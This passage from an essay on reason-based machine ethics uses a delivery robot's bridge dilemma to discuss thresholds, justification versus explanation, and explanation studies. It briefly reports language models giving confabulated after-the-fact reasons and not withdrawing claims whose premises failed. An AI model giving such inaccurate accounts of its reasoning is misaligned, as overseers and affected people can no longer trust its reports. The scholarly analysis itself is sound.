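The worst-case method becomes dangerous when the competing duty is serious. Suppose somebody is on the bridge, and pushing them off counts 60 against crossing. In the worst case, waiting has 100 counting against it, so the robot crosses and pushes a real person into the water to reach what is probably a jacket. Under the expected-value method, only 0.1 × 100 = 10 counts against waiting, so the robot waits.

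In general, if the possible harm has weight W and probability p, and the certain harm of preventing it has weight w, acting has the higher expected value when

p × W > w.

The robot should therefore risk delivering a parcel late if the chance of a drowning is above 1%, but push someone off the bridge only if it is above 60%. No single threshold for the label *drowning* works for both cases. With a threshold of 50%, the robot would keep to its delivery schedule even when the chance of a drowning was just under 50%, and with a threshold of 5%, it would push people off the bridge on weak evidence.

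Default logic can produce similar behavior with a second label. An engineer could add the rule *possibly drowning* → *investigate* and rank it above the promise but below the duty to wait. If there were a 10% chance that someone was drowning, the robot would cross an empty bridge to investigate but wait at an occupied one. This avoids putting parcels and lives on a common scale, but finer distinctions need more labels, each with its own threshold. Expected value adjusts the threshold automatically, as long as the weights are defensible and the probabilities are accurate. A robot that took its detector's 99% accuracy to mean that 99% of its alarms were real would still push people off the bridge when the detector had mistaken a jacket for a person.

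The robot might also be able to find out more before it chooses. If it could settle the question instantly with a searchlight, it would deliver on time in nine situations out of ten and carry out a rescue in the tenth, for an expected value of (9 × 101 + 100)/10 = 100.9, which is better than going straight to help. If the search takes time, it is still worthwhile as long as the delay lowers a real swimmer's chance of survival by less than nine percentage points.

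## Does the agent's reasoning justify what it did?

The agent's reasoning only partly justifies what it did. A proper scenario shows that an act follows from the agent's rules, their ranking and the facts it has recorded, but not that the rules are good, the ranking is right or the facts are true. For example, a robot that pushes someone off a bridge to reach a floating jacket can produce a valid derivation for doing so.

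### Explaining an act and justifying it

An explanation describes how an act came about, while a justification gives grounds for thinking it acceptable. *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (Letia and Groza, 2013) illustrates the difference with an agent that misses a delivery deadline. If its own supplier hasn't sent the parts, that explains the delay but doesn't justify it. An emergency can justify the delay, because emergencies can release people from such duties. In the bridge example, "the guard network scored the move south below its threshold" may fully explain why the robot pushed somebody, but it doesn't justify the push.

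In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) connect explanation with motivating reasons and justification with normative ones. An appeals court, for example, usually reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without asking what really moved the judge. Babic and colleagues conclude that people affected by an automated decision need a justification more than an explanation.

If they are right, somebody could write a justification for any agent after the event, even one without rules. The reward-trained robot in Dargasz's experiments waited for people to cross, and an observer could defend this by pointing out that the swimmer had time to spare. But that fact may have had nothing to do with why the robot waited, so the defence gives no assurance that it will wait next time. In the reason-based robot, the rule in the justification is the same rule that blocked the move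 south. It will block that move again whenever the robot detects the same facts, until somebody changes the rules or their ranking.

### The reasons there are and the reasons the robot has

Baum and colleagues call an act *externally* justified if the normative reasons there are favour it overall, and *internally* justified if the normative reasons the agent has favour it overall. The two can come apart. Assume that rescuing really should take priority over waiting:

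| Robot's rules | What happens | Internally justified? | Externally justified? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both, with rescue ranked first | It crosses an occupied bridge to save a swimmer | Yes | Yes |
| Only the rule to wait | It waits for someone to cross while a swimmer drowns | Yes | No |
| None | It stops to recharge, which happens to let someone cross | No | Yes |
| Both, with rescue ranked first | Its rescue network fails, and it stays put while a swimmer drowns | No | No |

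The case where the robot mistakes a floating jacket for a drowning person is harder to classify. Normative reasons are facts, and nobody is drowning, so the robot has a false label rather than a reason. By this definition, pushing someone aside to reach the jacket isn't even internally justified, although the derivation looks exactly like the one for a real rescue. We often excuse people who act on a reasonable mistake, but whether the robot can be excused in a similar way seems to depend on how carefully the designers tested its detector.

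An agent can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss this as a question of *fittingness*. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, but someone who gives the same amount because most doctors have brown eyes does not. In *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment*, Muskalla (2025) uses *reason alignment* for the aim that an agent do the right thing, in permissible ways and for the right reasons.

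With a shield, the agent's reasoning only partly justifies what it does. When the robot waits by moving west, the person on the bridge is the reason it doesn't go south, but it goes west because its delivery policy rates that move highest. The reasoning therefore justifies staying off the bridge but not the choice of direction. And if the delivery policy would have chosen west anyway, the shield made no difference to what the robot did.

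### Building a justification from a proper scenario

Jahn and colleagues regard a reason-based inference as itself an explicit justification, because it shows which considerations the system weighed and how it balanced them. People affected by an act still need a version they can read. A program could produce one in four steps:

1. List the triggered rules and the fact that triggered each one.
2. Name the rules that prevailed, which are those in the proper scenario the robot followed.
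3. For each triggered rule that the robot didn't follow, name the rule that defeated it and their ranking. If no rule defeated it, name the conflict that kept it out.
4. Change one fact or priority at a time, work out the proper scenarios again, and list the changes that would have altered the verdict.

Cancelled reasons need a separate entry, since an excluded rule isn't triggered and would otherwise be missing from the list.

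For the bridge dilemma, the steps give the following results. In the unranked case, suppose that the random draw has selected waiting.

| Part of the justification | Rescue ranked above waiting | No ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triggered reasons | Someone on the bridge (wait); someone drowning (rescue) | The same |
| Rule followed | Rescue | Wait |
| Rule not followed | Wait: the rescue rule defeats it, since δ₁ < δ₂ and the robot can't do both | Rescue: it conflicts with waiting, and neither rule outranks the other |
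| Verdict | Rescuing was required | Waiting was permissible, and so was rescuing |
| If nobody had been drowning | Waiting required | Waiting required |
| If nobody had been on the bridge | Rescuing still required | Rescuing required |
| If the robot could have done both | Both required | Both required |
| If the ranking had been different | Waiting required if ranked first; either permissible if unranked | The higher-ranked duty required |

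In plain English, the ranked justification might read: "The robot crossed because a person was drowning. There was a reason to wait because someone was on the bridge, but rescue takes priority, and the robot could not do both." The unranked one might read: "Waiting was permissible because someone was on the bridge. Rescuing the swimmer was also permissible, because the robot could not do both and had no ranking of the two."

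The swimmer's family will want to know why the robot waited rather than attempting a rescue. The only true answer is that a random draw selected waiting, which explains the choice but doesn't count in its favour. Citing the person on the bridge again would be misleading, because that person would have been there whichever way the draw went. The operator may have good reasons for using a draw, but those reasons don't favour waiting over a rescue attempt.

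*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) argues that cases in which reasons don't settle the choice are a problem for attempts to keep automated systems under meaningful human control. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*.

A justification should at least disclose when this has happened. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) describes an agent whose explanations depend on whether the argument for an action belongs to every extension or only to one. In one example, the agent issues a warning because preventing harm to a patient outweighs violating two other duties. Nothing attacks that argument, and there is only one extension, so the argument belongs to every extension. The ranked rescue at the bridge has this stronger kind of support, while only one of two extensions supports the unranked decision to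 wait.

The program also has to use the rules as they stood when the robot acted. Suppose the robot waited, and a judge then corrected it so that it now ranks rescue first. An engineer who reconstructs the justification from the updated rules will conclude that waiting was forbidden, although the robot's reasons permitted it at the time.

### Why "what would have changed it" isn't enough

The fourth step isn't sufficient by itself, although people often just want to know what would have made the difference. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) shows why with a hiring system that advises against April. Its only explanation is that it would have recommended her if her mother hadn't bribed Yale to admit her. Herbert, the manager who has to decide, can't tell from this whether the bribe counted against April as evidence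 of poor character, cancelled her Yale degree as a reason to hire her, or did both. He might accept one of these lines of reasoning and reject the other.

The same ambiguity arises when a lifeguard radios the robot to leave a swimmer's rescue to her. A reader can't tell from "Without the message, the robot would have gone to the rescue" whether the message cancelled the reason to rescue or counted against a rescue. The robot was still free to help across an empty bridge if the message only cancelled the reason, but had to keep away if it counted against helping. An explanation should therefore state which facts were reasons, which modified other reasons, and how strong the reasons were or, in a ranked system, what priorities they had.

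An agent's explanation of its reasoning can get long. Baum, Köhl and Schmidt, in *Two Challenges for CI Trustworthiness and How to Address Them*, require explanations to be accurate and graspable. A therapy assistant that has recorded forty private details could easily produce an accurate list that nobody will read. Baum, Mantel and colleagues suggest giving the most relevant reasons first and the rest on request. What is relevant depends on who is asking. The person in the water needs to hear about the swimmer and the ranking, while an engineer may need the guard network's scores.

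### A robot that explains its shopping

Researchers had built systems that justify their acts by norms before anyone put Horty's logic into a learning agent. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) challenged the field to build such systems. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presented a system that answers questions about a simulated shopping robot. The robot's user wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one, though it could also walk out without paying.

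The robot has two rules, written in a logic with operators for "always" (G) and "eventually" (F):

- G ¬(*leave* ∧ *holding*(o) ∧ ¬*bought*(o)): never leave with an item you haven't bought
- F(*leave* ∧ *holding*(o)): leave with every item

The severity of a rule violation is the number of items for which the robot violates the rule. The rule against stealing has higher priority, so the robot minimises thefts first and missing items second.

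| What the robot does | Items stolen | Items missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys the glasses or the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Buys one and steals the other | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The robot buys the glasses. When a user asks why something happened, the system first checks whether it did happen and then whether there was an alternative. If the user asks why the robot didn't buy everything, the system answers that this was impossible. If there was an alternative, the system constructs one and compares its rule violations with those of what the robot did. When asked why the robot didn't leave with both items, the system answers that this would have broken a more important rule. If the user asks further, it describes the theft and says that stealing the glasses is worse than leaving the watch behind.

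When asked why the robot bought the glasses, the system answers that the robot could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. This is the unranked dilemma in a shop setting, and the system doesn't falsely claim that the robot preferred the glasses.

Kasenberg and colleagues showed each of 89 people one of three kinds of written dialogue. One group read the system's full answers. Another read vague answers, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules, without details. A third read answers that translated the formulas almost literally. Participants rated on a five-point scale how well they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, how well they understood how it made decisions, and how much they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way.

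The full answers scored significantly higher than both alternatives on the two questions about understanding. On trust, they scored significantly higher than the literal formulas (p = 0.004), but their advantage over the vague answers was not quite significant (p = 0.060).

These are people's impressions of their own understanding. The study didn't test whether they could predict what the robot would do next, and every answer came from a robot that did follow its rules. It therefore cannot show whether good explanations help people notice a robot that doesn't deserve their trust. If fluent answers raise trust in any robot, they could make an untrustworthy one more dangerous.

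The system also assumes that the robot always acts optimally by its own rules, so it can never answer that the alternative would have been better. That would often have been the correct answer for Dargasz's robot, for example when it pushed people off a bridge because its guard network hadn't recognised the danger. The four-step procedure has the same gap if it starts from the proper scenario and assumes that the robot complied. It should first check what the robot actually did, using later evidence such as a person in the water.

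### Valid derivations from bad rules

Suppose the delivery company's supervisors have taught the robot that delivering a late parcel takes priority over rescuing a drowning person. The robot delivers the parcel, and the program reports that someone was drowning, that the parcel was late and that delivery takes priority. The act is indefensible even though every step of the reasoning is correct. Baum and colleagues accept that the reasoning is only as good as its inputs, and claim that the robot's acts are morally justified only on the assumption that it has learned good reasons. Checking the derivation cannot establish that the reasons are good.

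What the derivation can do is show people where to object. Baum, Mantel and colleagues distinguish *disagreements of fact* from *disagreements of relation*, which concern what counts in favour of what, and how strongly. Imagine three complaints from somebody the robot has pushed off the bridge:

- "Nobody was drowning." This disputes a fact, and the remedy may be a better detector.
- "You could have gone along the shore." This also disputes a fact, namely that the robot couldn't both wait and rescue, and the remedy is a better account of its options.
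- "You should have let me cross first." This disputes the ranking.

For a reward-trained robot, the only justification may be that it maximised its reward, which Knoks and Slavkovik call uninformative. A written justification can even expose faults in the logic. Under Horty's preliminary definition of defeat, the duty to rescue a swimmer can cancel the robot's duty to wait even when the swimmer is too far away to save. Most readers would notice the fault in the resulting justification: "The robot did not wait because rescue takes priority, and it did not attempt a rescue because none was possible."

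Some faults don't show up in any single justification, and someone has to compare outcomes across many cases to find them. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and turns away Black patients four times as often as White ones. White patients might be sicker, or the hospital's measure might miss illness in Black patients more often. Either way, the hospital would give the same respectable reason for each refusal. Likewise, if the robot's detector tends to overlook children, each justification will be correct that the robot had no record of anyone drowning.

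Babic and colleagues also doubt that anyone could or should automate moral justification, because descriptive facts can't determine which ethical principle to adopt. The procedure above is compatible with this view because it automates only the derivation and leaves the choice of principles to the people who supply and correct the rules.

### Does an AI system have reasons of its own?

Baum, Mantel and colleagues want systems such as the one that assesses April to explain their recommendations by their motivating reasons. They propose a "functional" account, on which a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of it. They argue that if Herbert puts April among the top three candidates and the system doesn't, he can't sensibly settle the disagreement without knowing the system's reasons. The system may be biased,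 or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs.

Graff (2025) rejects this account in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. Philosophers have two main kinds of theory about what it is to act for a reason, and Graff argues that black-box models do not meet the conditions of either.

On one view, motivating reasons are causes or dispositions of the agent. But someone who acts for a reason also treats it as favouring the act, and it is unclear how a black-box model's internal states could amount to that attitude. On another view, to give someone's reasons is to interpret the act so that it looks good from that person's point of view. This requires a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns, and an interpreter who can correctly answer further questions about why something mattered. Graff recommends causal explanations instead,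 warning that talk of reasons may raise false expectations and lead people to rely on the systems too much.

The objection has less force against the bridge robot because an engineer can inspect its reasoning unit and see that the label *drowning* triggered a rule and that the shield then removed certain moves. That satisfies the functional account but not Graff, since the robot has no concern for the swimmer. Its records trace the rule back to a judge's correction and give no further reason why drowning matters. Graff goes further in the thesis and denies that present or foreseeable AI systems have moral reasons at all, because they don't share our form of life. If Graff is right, "the reasons the robot has" is a figure of speech for the reasons that people have encoded in it.

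A justification doesn't need motivating reasons. The program can replace "I waited because I didn't want to hurt anyone" with "waiting was permissible because someone was on the bridge". The second sentence makes no claim about the robot's attitudes and is less likely to encourage the kind of mistake Graff worries about. Someone who thinks the robot cares about not hurting anyone will expect it to stop for a dog on the bridge, even though the robot has no rule about dogs.

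### Reasons that played no part in the choice

Baum, Mantel and colleagues require an explanation to cite information that actually contributed to the result, not *confabulations*, which are plausible reasons made up afterwards. This is hard to guarantee with language models, because a model asked to explain its answer generates more text, which may have little to do with how it arrived at the answer.

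One method is to approximate the model with a simpler one. LIME, a widely used program of this kind, takes one decision, such as refusing a loan to an applicant called Steve, and fits a linear model that behaves like the original for similar applicants. Steve might learn that a higher income would have got him the loan. Baum, Mantel and colleagues think a similar approximation could supply reasons. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation, because another applicant would get a different linear model and none of these models describes how the original works.

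Such approximations are still useful for finding faults. If one indicates that an image classifier labels animals as wolves because of snow in the picture, an engineer knows what to investigate. But an approximation is much weaker as a defence of a decision that harmed someone.

*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) applies a different test, based on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that giving a reason means taking on commitments. If one of your reasons turns out to be false, you have to repair or withdraw any claims you based on it. Muhammad took a short answer by Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, then introduced a finding that contradicted one of the answer's optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it didn't clearly take back what it had said. The test is a good one, but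 one answer from one model is weak evidence about language models in general. The bridge robot passes a simple version of the test, because if an engineer deletes the label *drowning*, every conclusion that depended on it disappears.

GRACE, the design for binding language-model agents by reasons, combines both kinds of system. Its moral module can pass its derivation to the language model, so that the model may learn why some acts are off limits. That derivation determines which types of action the guard permits. But when a patient threatens to harm himself and asks the assistant not to intervene, two duties conflict and neither is ranked above the other, so the language model chooses between them. If it calls for help, its explanation may be that the risk was high, but the moral module's record shows only that calling for help was permissible.

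An operator could test the model's account by rerunning the conversation many times with signs of lower risk but the same two duties. If the assistant calls for help just as often, the level of risk probably didn't make the difference. If it calls less often, the account gains some support, although the model could still have misdescribed that particular choice. Jahn and colleagues plan to study the quality of GRACE's justifications with real people. Until such tests exist, the operator should keep the two parts of the record separate and present the model's account as unverified.
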